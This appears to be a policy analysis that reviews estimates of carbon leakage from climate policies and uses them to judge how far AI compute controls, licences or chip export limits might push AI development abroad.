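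The cleanest comparison is the Energy Modeling Forum's 2012 study, to which twelve expert groups contributed, according to the University of Oldenburg's *Border carbon adjustment* page. The models shared one dataset and one policy, in which a coalition of developed countries reduced global emissions by 10%. *The Role of Border Carbon Adjustment in Unilateral Climate Policy* (Böhringer, Balistreri and Rutherford, 2012) reports mean leakage of 12% (range 5% to 19%) without a border adjustment and 8% (range 2% to 12%) with one. Since the data and policy were the same, the nearly fourfold spread without an adjustment must come largely from how the groups built their models.

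Branger and Quirion (2013), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, collected 310 estimates from 25 studies published between 2004 and 2012. Leakage was typically between 5% and 25% without a border adjustment, with a mean of 14%. With an adjustment, it was typically between −5% and 15%, with a mean of 6%. Some copies of the abstract omit the minus sign, so the second range appears as 5% to 15% and leaves out the cases in which the policy reduced emissions abroad. The agreement between these results and the Energy Modeling Forum's is weaker confirmation than it seems, because 14 of the 25 studies appeared in the same journal special issue as the Forum's results.

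Later reviews give higher figures. Fadinger and colleagues put leakage from EU climate policy at about 10% to 30% of the emissions saved. Chen and colleagues found a mean leakage rate of 27% across the modelling studies they reviewed, but they call this figure illustrative and warn against applying it to any particular scheme. Their sample includes American states that can import electricity from neighbours over existing power lines. One model, by Caron and colleagues, gives a rate of 45% under California's scheme.

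| Source | What it covers | Leakage without a border adjustment | Leakage with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Böhringer and colleagues | One policy in several models of the world economy | 5% to 19%, mean 12% | 2% to 12%, mean 8% |
| Branger and Quirion | 310 estimates from 25 studies | Typically 5% to 25%, mean 14% | Typically −5% to 15%, mean 6% |
| Chen and colleagues | 25 modelling studies of emissions trading | −8% to 90%, mean 27%, all scenarios together | About 8 percentage points lower |

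Babiker's rates, from 25% to 130%, lie mostly outside this range. Branger and Quirion included only studies that also simulated a border adjustment, and the highest leakage rate they report without one is 41%. Babiker models a few large firms with economies of scale and interchangeable products, so an order that moves abroad lowers the foreign plant's cost per unit, and the plant then wins further orders.

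The IPCC gave a reason to doubt estimates of very high carbon leakage. The energy-intensive industries that could move abroad produce only 15% to 20% of industrialised countries' emissions. Leakage can be very high only if most of the cut in emissions comes from those industries moving, but governments have usually protected them with exemptions or free allowances.

Neither reason applies well to AI inputs. Frontier developers are few and large, and they spread the cost of training over all their customers. A strand of DNA is the same from any supplier. A cap on large training runs applies to an activity that can move, and exempting the most mobile developers would defeat the cap's purpose. Babiker's assumptions fit frontier AI better than they fit steel, so 14% is not a natural starting point for estimating leakage from a compute cap.

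### Which assumptions drive the results

The share of the world that joins is the most consistent influence on leakage. In Branger and Quirion's statistical analysis, leakage falls by about 7 percentage points when the coalition grows from Europe (15% of world emissions in 2004) to the developed countries plus China but without Russia (71%). Chen and colleagues find a much steeper effect, with leakage falling 4.7 points for every additional 10 points of world emissions that a scheme covers. The direction makes sense, because a larger coalition leaves fewer foreign factories to take over production and fewer foreign consumers to burn the fuel that its cuts make cheaper.

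Leakage also depends on which countries join. Chen and colleagues cite a simulation by Paroussos and colleagues in which leakage through lost competitiveness falls from 28% to 3% once China joins the EU's effort. China has a huge market and makes many of the goods whose production would otherwise shift there.

The chip formula gives a similar result for the price route. If eF is 0.8 and eS is 0.2, L is 62% when non-adopters buy 40% of the chips, 44% when they buy 20%, and 29% when they buy 10%. If output is fixed, L stays at 100% until the last buyer joins. A large coalition therefore reduces leakage less for chips than for steel if chip factories run at full capacity whatever the price.

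The other main influences on the leakage rate are Armington elasticities and fuel supply elasticities. Branger and Quirion estimate that the rate is about 3.4 percentage points higher with high Armington elasticities than with low ones. They could not test fuel supply elasticities because most studies did not report them, which is a serious gap. In the simulations of EU policy in *Understanding Carbon Leakage* (Böhringer and Rosendahl, 2026), the fuel-price route causes more leakage than lost competitiveness does, unless fuel supply responds strongly to price and fuel demand responds weakly. An older model by Kuik and Gerlagh, cited by the IPCC, gives a central leakage estimate of 11%, also mainly due to lower energy prices.

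Even a carefully chosen elasticity may change with the size of the cut in demand. Boeters and Bollen show that the usual way of representing fuel supply makes producers less responsive as the cut grows. Leakage from each further tonne then rises sharply when a large coalition sets a strict target, especially if the coalition includes fuel exporters. They regard this as an undesirable artefact of the modelling and propose a version with a constant elasticity, in which leakage rates are steadier. Chip supply might instead become more responsive as the cut grows. A 5% fall in orders could leave every factory full, while a 40% fall would leave some idle and cancel plans for others, so the two cases should not share one value of eS.

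Simulations differ on whether a stricter policy raises the leakage rate. Branger and Quirion compare two studies in which Europe cuts its emissions by 10%, 20% or 30%. As the cut deepens, the leakage rate falls from 32% to 29% to 27% in the study by Alexeeva-Talebi and colleagues, but rises from 15.3% to 17.9% to 21% in the one by Böhringer and colleagues. Leaked tonnes increase with the target in both studies, and the rate rises only if they increase proportionally faster than the cut at home.

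The reviews also disagree about the effect of model type. For policies without a border adjustment, Branger and Quirion find leakage about 6 points higher in general equilibrium models than in partial ones, which mostly omit the fuel-price route. Chen and colleagues find it 17 points lower in general equilibrium models. Chen and colleagues' partial models often cover electricity or a single carbon-intensive industry, where leakage is high, while Branger and Quirion had few partial models to compare. Both explanations depend on which activities and routes a study includes. Branger and Quirion's analysis leaves about half the variation between estimates unexplained, even without the outliers.

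### What a border adjustment does in the models

Whenever Branger and Quirion could compare the same scenario with and without a border adjustment, the adjustment lowered leakage, in most cases by between 1 and 15 percentage points. After allowing for other differences between the studies, they estimate an average reduction of 6 points. The gap between mean leakage with and without an adjustment is larger, at 8 points, because the two sets of scenarios also differ in other ways. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, the review by Chen and colleagues, gives a reduction of about 8 points.

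These estimates come from models that share much of their economic theory. *Climate Protection Scenarios until 2050 Considering CO2 Price Differences and Carbon Leakage* (2025) is a useful check because it uses both a general equilibrium model and a post-Keynesian one, which makes different assumptions about how economies work. Results from both models suggest that an effective CBAM can do much to counter the risk of leakage.

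How much a border adjustment reduces leakage depends on its design. In Branger and Quirion's analysis, covering every sector instead of only the energy-intensive ones lowers leakage by a further 10.7 percentage points, rebates for exporters lower it by 4.1, and charging for the foreign producer's actual emissions instead of a domestic producer's lowers it by 2.7. If Europe alone cut emissions by 20%, they predict leakage of 17% without an adjustment, 7% with one that covers all sectors, and 0% with all three features. The margin of error is very wide, and the last figure could be anywhere from −21% to 21%. Few of the underlying studies varied these features separately, so the ranking is more useful than the exact numbers.

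A border adjustment cannot do much about the fuel-price route. Branger and Quirion give this as the most likely reason why some leakage remains after the adjustment in most general equilibrium models but not in partial equilibrium models. Consistent with this, Böhringer and Rosendahl find in theory that border adjustments work better when fuel supply responds strongly to price. If chip supply responds weakly, a charge on AI services from abroad would leave most of the leakage through chip prices in place.

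Chen and colleagues recommend supply-side measures, such as a tax on extracting fossil fuels, for the part of carbon leakage that a border charge misses. Countries that import most of their oil can do little of this, because the wells are elsewhere. Countries that adopt AI controls could be better placed, because American companies design most of the leading AI chips and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them. If the United States and Taiwan both joined a cap on large training runs, they could also require licenses for chip exports, so that the chips freed by the cap did not go to developers outside it. The chipmakers would then lose sales at home and abroad, and any competitor outside the coalition would have a larger market to itself.

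## Reading the observed estimates of carbon leakage

Simulations of carbon leakage depend on assumptions about how buyers and producers respond to prices. Ex-post studies, which measure what happened after a policy took effect, need different assumptions because nobody can observe what a steelmaker would have sold or built without the carbon price. Researchers base their estimates of this on firms, industries or countries that the policy affected less, so the accuracy of those estimates depends on how suitable the comparison is.

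Chen and colleagues, who also reviewed the simulations, found 38 ex-post studies of emissions trading. They dropped those with a medium or high risk of bias, sorted the remaining 23 by what the researchers had measured, and pooled the results where studies were similar enough.

| What the researchers measured | Studies pooled | Pooled effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| International trade | 3 | 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.09) |
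| Power generation just outside the regulated American states | 4 | 0.22 (−0.03 to 0.46) |
| Emissions at a company's unregulated sites | 4 | 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) |
| Investment outside the regulated area | 4 | 1.07 (0.54 to 1.59) |

An interval that includes zero is consistent with no effect, so only the investment result is clearly positive. The estimates are relative changes in different quantities, such as the value of imports or the number of subsidiaries abroad, rather than leakage rates. They are better evidence of whether something moved than of how much. Each row is also based on only three or four studies.

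Hemmerlé and colleagues estimate leakage rates for trade in manufactured goods between 2000 and 2020. They use a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from features such as their size and distance, to estimate how much more carbon a country imports when its climate policy becomes stricter. For each sector in each country, they compare that rise with the cut in domestic emissions. The median leakage rate is about 3% and the average is about 14%.

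A gap that wide between the median and the average means a minority of pairs have very high rates. For example, if nine pairs in ten had a rate of 3% and the tenth had 113%, the median would be 3% and the average 14%. The high rates occur mainly in small open economies and in sectors with high emissions, such as basic metals. Neither figure measures the leakage from a country's whole climate policy, because that leakage depends on which sectors make the cuts. The 14% average probably matches the mean of the simulations that Branger and Quirion collected only by coincidence, since the simulations also include leakage through fuel prices.

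Carbon taxes and emissions trading raised both the volume of imports and the carbon emitted per unit imported. Support for clean technology and rules that set no carbon price tended to lower the carbon per unit.

### Carbon in traded goods

The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty agreed in 1997, set binding emission limits for 37 industrialised countries and the EU but none for developing countries such as China and India. Aichele and Felbermayr (2011), in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, tested whether countries with limits began to import more carbon from countries without them. They estimated the carbon emitted in making the goods that 40 countries traded between 1995 and 2007, including the emissions from inputs such as electricity. They counted a country as having a binding limit from the year it ratified one.

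The method controls for anything that changed for a country as a whole in a given year. If Chinese exports surged everywhere after 2001, only the extra growth in exports to committed countries counts as leakage. By this measure, commitment raised carbon imports from uncommitted countries by about 8%. The effect was robust in at least five of the twelve industries, including basic metals, paper, and mineral products such as cement, but not in textiles or wood.

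The 8% is a rise in imports, and converting it to a leakage rate requires an estimate of how much the treaty cut emissions at home. For example, if producing a country's imports from uncommitted countries emits 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, an 8% rise adds 16 million. Leakage is then 40% if the treaty cut domestic emissions by 40 million tonnes, but only 10% if it cut them by 160 million. According to *Revisiting Carbon Leakage* (Misch and Wingender, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, Aichele and Felbermayr later combined their import estimate with an earlier estimate of the domestic cut and arrived at about 40%.

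I would not put much weight on that figure.

The treaty's first limits applied from 2008, after the data end, so the study measures what followed ratification, before any limit was binding. It also treats a country that ratified and did little the same as one that taxed carbon heavily. Aichele and Felbermayr expect this kind of error to pull their estimate towards zero. Misch and Wingender report two objections that could mean the estimate is too large. Naegele and Zaklan doubt that anyone has shown how the treaty would have raised imports, and other critics note that a country's Kyoto status is the same for all its industries, which makes the treaty's effect hard to separate from other economic shocks.

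Naegele and Zaklan (2019) measured trade flows by both value and carbon content and found no evidence that the EU ETS had caused leakage in European manufacturing. Chen and colleagues point out that most research on the scheme covers its first three phases, from 2005 to 2020, when generous free allocation shielded vulnerable industries. Among the trade studies they reviewed, only Wang and Kuusi (2024), who used newer data on the carbon in imports, found any leakage, and it was small.

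In *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk of carbon leakage*, OECD researchers Teusch, D'Arcangelo and colleagues (2024) assembled carbon prices for aluminium, cement and steel plants in 140 countries, drawing on satellite observations. A $1 per tonne increase in the carbon price cut emissions from cement and steel plants by 1.3% on average. By their own back-of-the-envelope calculation, a rise in emissions through trade offset about 13% of these cuts.

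Leakage through trade may also be temporary. Wang (2025), in *Carbon Leakage through Supply Chain Adjustments*, used sudden movements in the EU allowance price around policy announcements, which are unlikely to reflect the general state of the economy. After a shock that tightened policy, the share of carbon-intensive inputs that 29 European countries bought from eight emerging economies, including China and India, rose by up to 0.2 percentage points, peaking after about two years and then fading. Wang does not measure the emissions that moved. The response was also about as large in low-emitting sectors as in high-emitting ones, which is odd if carbon costs caused it. Wang attributes this to supply chains spreading the effect from one sector to another.

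### Multinationals, suppliers and new investment

A company with plants both inside and outside the EU could avoid part of the carbon price without building anything, by moving orders from its EU plants to the others. Chen and colleagues report that a 2022 study of multinationals by Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found no significant evidence of such shifts. Studies of shifts within companies can't detect orders lost to foreign rivals. Wang adds that research based on companies' emissions data often uses small samples, mostly of large listed firms.

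French manufacturers could have avoided the carbon price by buying carbon-intensive parts from unregulated suppliers. In Wang's summary, Colmer, Martin, Muûls and Wagner found that the EU ETS significantly reduced the emissions of regulated French firms, with no evidence of such outsourcing. This is good evidence that the cuts were real, but weaker evidence about leakage across the whole market, because comparing regulated and unregulated French firms would not reveal orders that both groups lost equally to foreign mills.

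Studies of new investment, by contrast, have found some leakage. Chen and colleagues report that Koch and Basse Mama (2019) found signs of it among German multinationals, and that others found signs among Italian firms. The effect was stronger in industries that trade a lot and in footloose industries, which need little heavy equipment and can move easily. D'Arcangelo and Galeotti, who also studied the EU ETS, found investment leakage mainly in polluting industries and judged the overall effect small.

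The clearest cases come from China, where several cities and provinces ran pilot carbon markets before the national one. Although the price averaged only about $5 per tonne, studies of the first three or four years found that regulated firms set up more subsidiaries elsewhere in China and abroad, and that some shifted emissions to unregulated sister companies. In Japan, by contrast, companies under the Tokyo and Saitama schemes cut emissions at their unregulated sites too.

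Counting subsidiaries can overstate leakage, because a new foreign subsidiary may be a sales office, or a factory that the company would have built anyway to serve local customers. China's Belt and Road programme was also making foreign investment cheaper in these years. The investment studies show that carbon prices affect where firms locate, but not how many tonnes of emissions moved abroad as a result.

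### Electricity between American states

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) caps emissions from power stations in several northeastern American states. Power lines connect these states to neighbours without a cap, so a utility can replace its own output with imports within hours. Fell and Maniloff (2018), which Chen and colleagues include, found that power companies under the cap turned to imports, mainly from efficient gas plants in nearby states, instead of making their coal plants cleaner.

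The leakage rate is lower than the share of generation that moved because the imports came from cleaner plants. Suppose a coal plant inside the cap emits 1 tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, and the gas plant that replaces it outside emits 0.4 tonnes. All of the generation has moved, but leakage is 40%, and total emissions have fallen by 0.6 tonnes per megawatt-hour.

The pooled results are consistent with this account but don't firmly support it. Non-coal generation outside the capped states rose more (0.39) than coal generation did (0.05), but the interval for the larger estimate includes zero. Gas prices were also falling at the time, and Zhou and Huang (2021) attribute more of the shift towards gas to those prices than to the cap.

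### Energy prices in place of carbon prices

Carbon prices have been low and have varied little, which makes their effects hard to detect. Misch and Wingender instead use energy prices, which differ much more between countries and sectors, largely because of taxes. Their data cover 38 countries and 21 sectors from 2005 to 2015. When a sector's energy price rises by 1%, its domestic emissions fall by about 0.52%, the carbon in its exports falls by about 0.32%, and the carbon in imports barely changes.

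They convert these responses into a leakage rate with a simple formula:

L = (bX·X − bM·M) / (bY·Y)

Here X is the carbon in a country's exports, M the carbon in its imports and Y its own emissions. Each b is the percentage change in that quantity when energy prices rise by 1%. For Germany, X is 154 million tonnes, M is 217 million and Y is 456 million. A 1% rise in energy prices cuts the carbon in exports by 0.49 million tonnes, adds 0.03 million to imports and cuts domestic emissions by 2.38 million. Leakage is 0.53 divided by 2.38, or 22%.

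Leakage rates average 25% across countries, ranging from 7% for the United States to more than 40% for Luxembourg. The same three responses apply to every country, so these differences come entirely from how much carbon each country trades relative to its emissions. Higher leakage for small open economies is therefore built into the formula. Wang found a stronger import response in the European countries with lower GDP, which is more independent support for this pattern.

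Fifteen western European countries treated as one block have a leakage rate of 15%, which is lower than the rate for any of them alone, partly because trade among them no longer counts.

These estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the export response runs from about −0.02 to −0.62. With the other two responses held fixed, German leakage could be anywhere from about 3% to 42% (an illustration, not a figure from the paper). When Misch and Wingender let the responses of the fifteen European countries differ from the rest, the average falls from 25% to 15%. The formula also assumes that foreign buyers consume as much carbon as before, so it counts every tonne missing from German exports as a tonne emitted elsewhere. That overstates leakage if some buyers consume less. The formula also leaves out leakage through fuel prices, which would raise the estimate.

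### Why measured leakage is mostly low

Low carbon prices are the most common explanation for why studies have found little leakage. EU allowances cost less than €10 for most of 2012 to 2017. At €6, the steel plant from the earlier example, which emits 2 tonnes per tonne of steel, would pay €12 per tonne of steel even without free allowances. That is about 2% of a €640 price, and few builders would change supplier over it. The higher estimates from energy prices fit this explanation. The Chinese pilots do not, because firms there moved investment at $5 per tonne. A low price prevents leakage only if moving costs more than paying it, and a firm in a pilot city could move cheaply by putting its next plant in a neighbouring province under the same national laws.

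Free allocation is the second candidate. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, describes it as the main protection against leakage in the EU ETS. A reform of the EU rules reduced German manufacturers' free allowances by different amounts, and Köveker and Sogalla (2025), in *Mitigation versus Competitiveness*, compared firms that lost more with firms that lost less. Losing allowances led firms to emit less per unit of output, apparently by using energy more efficiently and not by outsourcing. It had no statistically significant effect on jobs, sales, investment or exports.

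This suggests that many German manufacturers did not need the protection they lost. The result applies less to steel and cement, since the EU gives the most free allowances to industries it considers carbon- and trade-intensive. The firms that lost the most were therefore probably the least likely to leave. Martin, Muûls and colleagues estimated in *Industry compensation under relocation risk* that the EU rules would overcompensate industry by about €6.7 billion a year, and that better targeting could cut the risk of job losses by two thirds at no extra cost. So free allocation probably explains some of the low leakage in the most exposed industries, and much less of it elsewhere.

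If small cost shares were the reason, leakage should be concentrated in industries where energy and carbon are a large part of costs. Hemmerlé and colleagues find this for basic metals, and Aichele and Felbermayr find it for metals, minerals and paper. Misch and Wingender, however, find no significant difference between energy-intensive, trade-exposed sectors and the rest in how exports and imports respond to energy prices. Domestic emissions fall less in the energy-intensive sectors, so the same loss of trade produces a higher leakage rate. Cost shares matter, but an industry with few cheap ways to cut emissions can have high leakage even if it loses no more customers than other industries.

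The best-supported explanation for low leakage is that firms have already paid for their plants. Saleem and Gozgor argue in ProMarket that steel and cement plants also depend on local infrastructure and customers. If so, existing production should stay where it is while new investment moves, and industries with little fixed equipment should move first. Chen and colleagues' pooled results show the first pattern, and the German and Italian studies show the second. An analyst who looks only at trade in the first few years after a policy could therefore miss most of the eventual leakage.

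Cost pass-through is the share of a cost increase that a firm recovers through higher prices. Firms that can pass on the carbon price keep their profits and have less reason to leave. But higher prices should drive customers to foreign suppliers unless something prevents them from switching, such as the cost of shipping cement. High pass-through is therefore often a sign that buyers have few alternatives, which keeps leakage low. Misch and Wingender's results fit this reading. Higher energy prices reduced exports but hardly raised imports, so firms seem to have kept their customers at home better than their customers abroad.

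Separately, some of the gap between simulations and measurements arises because comparing regulated and unregulated firms can't reveal leakage through cheaper fuel. For example, two German firms, one inside the EU ETS and one outside it, pay the same world price for coal. Chen and colleagues cite Caron (2022) for the general point that econometric studies of this kind can't estimate leakage across the whole economy.

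### Protected industries under modest prices

Observed carbon leakage was small for most of the industries and years in the data. These estimates don't show how an industry that could easily move would respond to a strict control without protection, because governments rarely imposed one on such an industry. They gave free allowances to the industries most likely to move, and those industries mostly stayed. Leakage was also low among industries with less protection, but most of them found it hard to move.

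The estimates also apply only near the prices in the data. Teusch and colleagues find that each additional dollar on the carbon price cuts emissions by 1.3%. At that rate, a $100 price would cut emissions by 130%, which is impossible. A leakage rate measured at low prices may also be wrong at high ones, though the error would be less obvious. Bruegel expects the EU to find it harder to balance cutting emissions and protecting industry as carbon prices rise and the remaining cuts become more difficult.

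American electricity comes closest to a case without protection against leakage. The RGGI states sell most of their allowances at auction, so power companies pay for most of what they emit. Allowances were cheap, but generation still appears to have moved to states outside the program.

For AI input controls, the evidence on carbon leakage is most useful for requirements that add a modest cost. The hypothetical developer described earlier, whose costs rose by 1% because of mandatory assessments, faces an increase in the same range as a European steelmaker paying €6 per tonne. A cap on large training runs or a refusal to ship a DNA order is not comparable, because nobody can pay to get past it. Low carbon leakage is therefore not evidence that either control would displace little activity.

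### A checklist for other inputs

Researchers found higher leakage, or found leakage where they otherwise found little, under the following conditions. The third column restates each condition as a question about any other controlled input.

| Condition | Carbon evidence | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Outside supply can reach buyers immediately | Power lines between American states | Can buyers get the same thing from outside within days or weeks, without anyone building new capacity? |
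| The adopting area is small and trades heavily | Small open economies in the estimates by Hemmerlé and colleagues and Misch and Wingender | What share of world supply and demand is inside the adopting countries? |
| Firms have sites outside or can open them cheaply | Subsidiaries and sister companies in the Chinese pilots | Do the controlled firms already own or rent capacity outside? |
| The activity needs little fixed equipment | Footloose German and Italian firms | Which parts of the activity are tied to a place, and who owns them? |
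| Firms are about to build new capacity | Stronger results for investment than for trade | How much of the capacity that will exist in five years has yet to be built? |
| Compliance is expensive and firms have few cheap ways to adapt | Basic metals | How much does the control add to costs, and can a firm reduce that without moving? |

The first and third questions matter most. In the Chinese pilots the carbon price was very low, yet firms that could open a subsidiary elsewhere did so. Even when compliance is cheap, an analyst should check how cheaply firms can leave before dismissing displacement.

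## Estimating displacement from a compute control

Binding duties on AI developers are too recent for anyone to have measured how much development they move abroad. An analyst can start with the checklist from the carbon studies, then turn to two studies of how data centres respond to national rules, one on carbon prices and one on privacy law.

| Question | Duties on developers | Cap or ban on large runs | Limits on chip supply |
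|---|---|---|---|
| Can buyers get the same thing from outside quickly? | Customers can switch to a foreign model in a day | Only if a large enough cluster abroad has free time | Restricted buyers can rent chips in a third country, but few makers sell equivalents |
| What share of the world is inside? | Large if the United States adopts, small if only the EU does | The same | Large, because American firms design most AI chips and TSMC makes them |
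| Do firms already have capacity outside? | Yes, through cloud companies | Yes, but seldom in one large cluster | The restricted buyers are already outside |
| What is tied to a place? | Power and buildings, but not the model | The same | Chip factories |
| How much future capacity is still unbuilt? | Most of it | Most of it | Most of the rival chip industry |
| What does compliance cost? | Probably a few per cent of a run | The whole extra value of the larger run | The buyer cannot comply, only find substitutes |

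Complying with duties on developers costs little, but these firms already rent computers in many countries. The Chinese carbon pilots suggest that firms able to shift their work abroad this easily may do so even when compliance costs are low.

### Carbon prices and data centres

A data centre pays for carbon through its electricity bill, because power stations in the EU ETS pass on part of the cost of their allowances. In *Carbon leakage in AI-driven data center growth?* (2025), a study for the German Environment Agency, Schmid, Coroamă and colleagues estimated this cost and asked whether AI computing would leave Europe to avoid it. They used a published estimate that the rise in allowance prices between 2018 and 2021 had raised German electricity prices by €33 per megawatt-hour. For German data centres in 2022, that came to about €220 million, or 11% of their electricity bills of roughly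 €2 billion. They treated this as an upper bound, because allowance prices rose unusually fast in those years and Germany generates much of its power from coal and gas.

Experts interviewed by Schmid and colleagues said that electricity makes up at most a third of the total cost of a data centre, so carbon accounted for less than 4%. Energy is a smaller share of the cost of developing a model. Schmid and colleagues cite estimates of 6% for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 4% for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at American electricity prices. The same electricity would have cost the German data centres only about €0.75 billion in the United States. At German prices, energy might therefore be nearer 15% of the cost of a model like GPT-4, and carbon about 1.6% (these two figures are illustrative and do not come from the study).

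The gap between the German and American bills, €1.25 billion, is nearly six times the carbon cost. Operators who stayed in Germany had already accepted that gap, so the carbon cost is unlikely to have driven many of them out. Operators choosing sites for new data centres are a different group, and most of them have been building in the United States and China.

Much AI computing could technically move elsewhere. Schmid and colleagues assume that 60% of training and 40% of inference (running a finished model to answer queries) could be relocated. They split AI's 2024 electricity use of 43 terawatt-hours evenly between the two, which makes half of it movable. But their interviewees said that AI chips were busy at least 80% of the time, leaving at most 20% of capacity, or 8.6 terawatt-hours, to take in work from other places. These figures rest on assumptions and expert opinions, and they present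 the result as an upper limit.

Their figures allow a rough estimate of displacement from an American control. By their estimate, the United States accounts for 42% of the electricity that large data centres use. If AI computing follows the same pattern, about 9 terawatt-hours of American work was movable in 2024, and the rest of the world had room for about 5, or a little over 3 without China. The shortage of capacity abroad would have stopped about half of the movable work from leaving, or nearly two thirds if Chinese data centres were unavailable.

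That limit will not last. Schmid and colleagues project that AI will use 304 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2028. If electricity use is a fair guide to computing capacity, about six sevenths of the capacity in use that year will have been added since 2024, and its owners could choose where to put it. A single frontier run also uses only a small part of the world's spare capacity, but it needs tens of thousands of chips in one place, or in a few places with very fast connections.

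Schmid and colleagues conclude that carbon leakage from AI data centres is likely to be moderate. AI companies are competing for market share and care more about getting computing power soon than getting it cheaply, and the few large cloud companies can pass higher costs on to customers. One interviewee said that even the European energy crisis of 2022 and 2023 did not move much business to shared data centres outside Europe. Schmid and colleagues would expect more leakage if the industry built too many data centres and the empty ones began competing on price.

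The same reasoning applies to a licence fee. But it does not show that a delay would cause little displacement, because a developer that cares more about speed than cost will mind a three-month wait far more than a 2% fee.

### Rules that follow the user

Privacy laws have had the opposite effect to the displacement people fear from AI controls. In *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026) examined whether laws that restrict the transfer of residents' personal data abroad change where companies build data centres. They followed 158 countries from 2010 to 2024, by which time 71 had adopted rules at least as strict as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). For each adopter, they compared the number of new data centres before and after the law with the number in countries that had no such law at the time.

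Across all countries, adopters gained about 0.7 data centres a year, or 21%, but the margin of error was larger than the estimate. The effect was clearer in countries whose industries are close to final consumers, such as retail and other services that handle a lot of personal data. Openings in those countries rose by about 1.3 a year, a third above their earlier average. Openings hardly changed in countries that mainly produce inputs for other industries.

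The one-third figure is uncertain. Kässi and Lehdonvirta split their sample in several ways, which raises the odds that one split looks significant by chance. When they corrected for this, the result was no longer significant (p = 0.18), but it became significant (p = 0.001) once they also limited the influence of a few extreme country-years. They used a language model to classify the laws. A human coder agreed with it on all 20 laws in a random sample, but the model's classifications under two versions of its instructions matched in only 86% of cases.

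Two checks support the idea that the privacy laws themselves had an effect. Data centres for cryptocurrency mining, which handle no personal data, did not increase after the laws. They probably would have if governments had just been trying to attract data centres at the time. Stricter laws were also associated with larger increases in data centres, although few countries had the strictest kind.

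Openings in neighbouring countries did not change, so the new data centres don't seem to have been diverted from there. Kässi and Lehdonvirta did not test for movement between distant regions, such as Europe and North America. They consider it unlikely because long distances slow the response to users. This is reasonable for some services, but Schmid and colleagues note that a conversation feels natural with a delay of up to 300 milliseconds, well above the 80 to 100 that Kässi and Lehdonvirta give for connections between continents. Training has no user waiting for an answer, so delay is no reason to keep it nearby, and the test leaves out the moves that matter most for a compute control.

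Their explanation for the rise in openings is a simple model. A firm can buy computing power locally at a price pL or from abroad at a lower price pR. The law requires it to do at least a share ω of its computing at home, so it pays an average price of

p = pR + (pL − pR)·ω

A stricter law raises ω, which raises the average price. The firm then buys less computing power in total, but a larger share of what it buys is local.

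Suppose computing costs $1.00 per unit abroad and $1.20 at home, and a firm buys 100 units, 10 of them at home. A new law raises the required local share from 10% to 50%, which raises the average price from $1.02 to $1.10. If the firm cuts its purchases by about 2% for each 1% rise in price, it buys 86 units, 43 of them local. Total computing falls by 14%, while local computing more than quadruples. Local computing can fall too if it is very expensive. At $3.00 per local unit, raising the required share from 50% to 60% would cut the total by 17% and leave local computing slightly lower than before. Consistent with this, Kässi and Lehdonvirta find larger increases where electricity is cheaper.

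The law pulls computing in because it applies to the data of the country's residents, so a firm can't escape it by moving its computers elsewhere. The cheapest way to keep those residents as customers may be to bring computers into the country. A duty on anyone who sells models in a country also applies wherever the seller's computers are, but it doesn't require local computing, so it should neither push computing out nor pull much of it in. Schmid and colleagues expect the EU's AI Act to cause no geographic shift for this reason.

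If a rule applies to a firm because of who its customers are, the firm can still respond by not serving them. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* attributes delayed and withheld releases in Europe to data protection rules, and finds no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any. But the Act's provisions on general-purpose models applied for only ten months of the period studied, and authorities could not yet enforce them. Market access rules raise enough problems of their own to need separate treatment among the border measures.

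### A 2% licence and a ban

A hypothetical developer plans a training run that costs $500 million and expects the model to earn $900 million before that cost, for a profit of $400 million. The firm could instead train abroad, where a one-time setup cost of $100 million, spread over five runs, and 8% higher costs per run would add $60 million to each run.

The home government can either require a licence that adds $10 million (2%) to the cost of the run or ban runs of this size. Under the ban, the largest legal run would cost $200 million and earn $450 million.

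| Option | Profit per run |
|---|---|
| Train at home with no control | $400 million |
| Train at home with the licence | $390 million |
| Train the large model abroad | $340 million |
| Train at home with the licence, after a wait that loses $60 million in sales | $330 million |
| Train the smaller legal model at home | $250 million |

The firm pays for the licence and stays, but it moves abroad under the ban. Staying would cost it $10 million under the licence and $150 million under the ban, so it would accept a moving cost up to 15 times as high to escape the ban.

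An official might overlook two details that could lead the firm to move its training abroad rather than get the licence. The firm would move if the licence took long enough to lose it $60 million in sales. It would also move if it already had a suitable campus abroad where training cost only 1% more than at home, because moving would then cost $5 million, compared with $10 million for the licence.

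The example assumes that the firm can sell the model at home after training it abroad. If the ban also covered sales, and domestic customers provided 40% of the firm's earnings, the large run abroad would lose $20 million, and the firm would train the smaller model instead. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) describes this kind of contest as a game with three steps. A government regulates conduct on its own territory, companies comply or try to escape the rules, and the government then tolerates the escape or extends its rules across borders.

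Because only a few developers are capable of a large run, an analyst could make this comparison for each one. The result should be a probability, since nobody outside the firm knows its moving cost. Suppose there are five developers, and each has a 2% chance of moving a run abroad within a year under a licence and a 20% chance under a ban. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one moves is about 10% under the licence and 67% under the ban. The expected share of runs that move under the ban is 20%. If most of the harm comes from the first dangerous model, the chance that at least one developer moves matters more than the expected share.

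### What holds developers in place

The largest obstacle to a frontier AI company leaving the United States may be legal. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* (2026) argues that the executive branch could use existing export controls to stop such a company from relocating, and probably would. Some readers doubted this because the Trump administration had been lenient about chip exports. The author replied on the forum LessWrong that Nvidia and AMD keep their profits and jobs in the United States when they sell chips abroad, while a departing AI company would take some of its profits with it.

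This argument is convincing for a company that tries to move its headquarters and models all at once, but less so for one that stays American and builds its next cluster in a friendly country, which the same administration has encouraged. A single state also cannot use export controls. California could not stop a developer from moving a training run to Texas, and the developer would keep its American customers, staff and legal protection.

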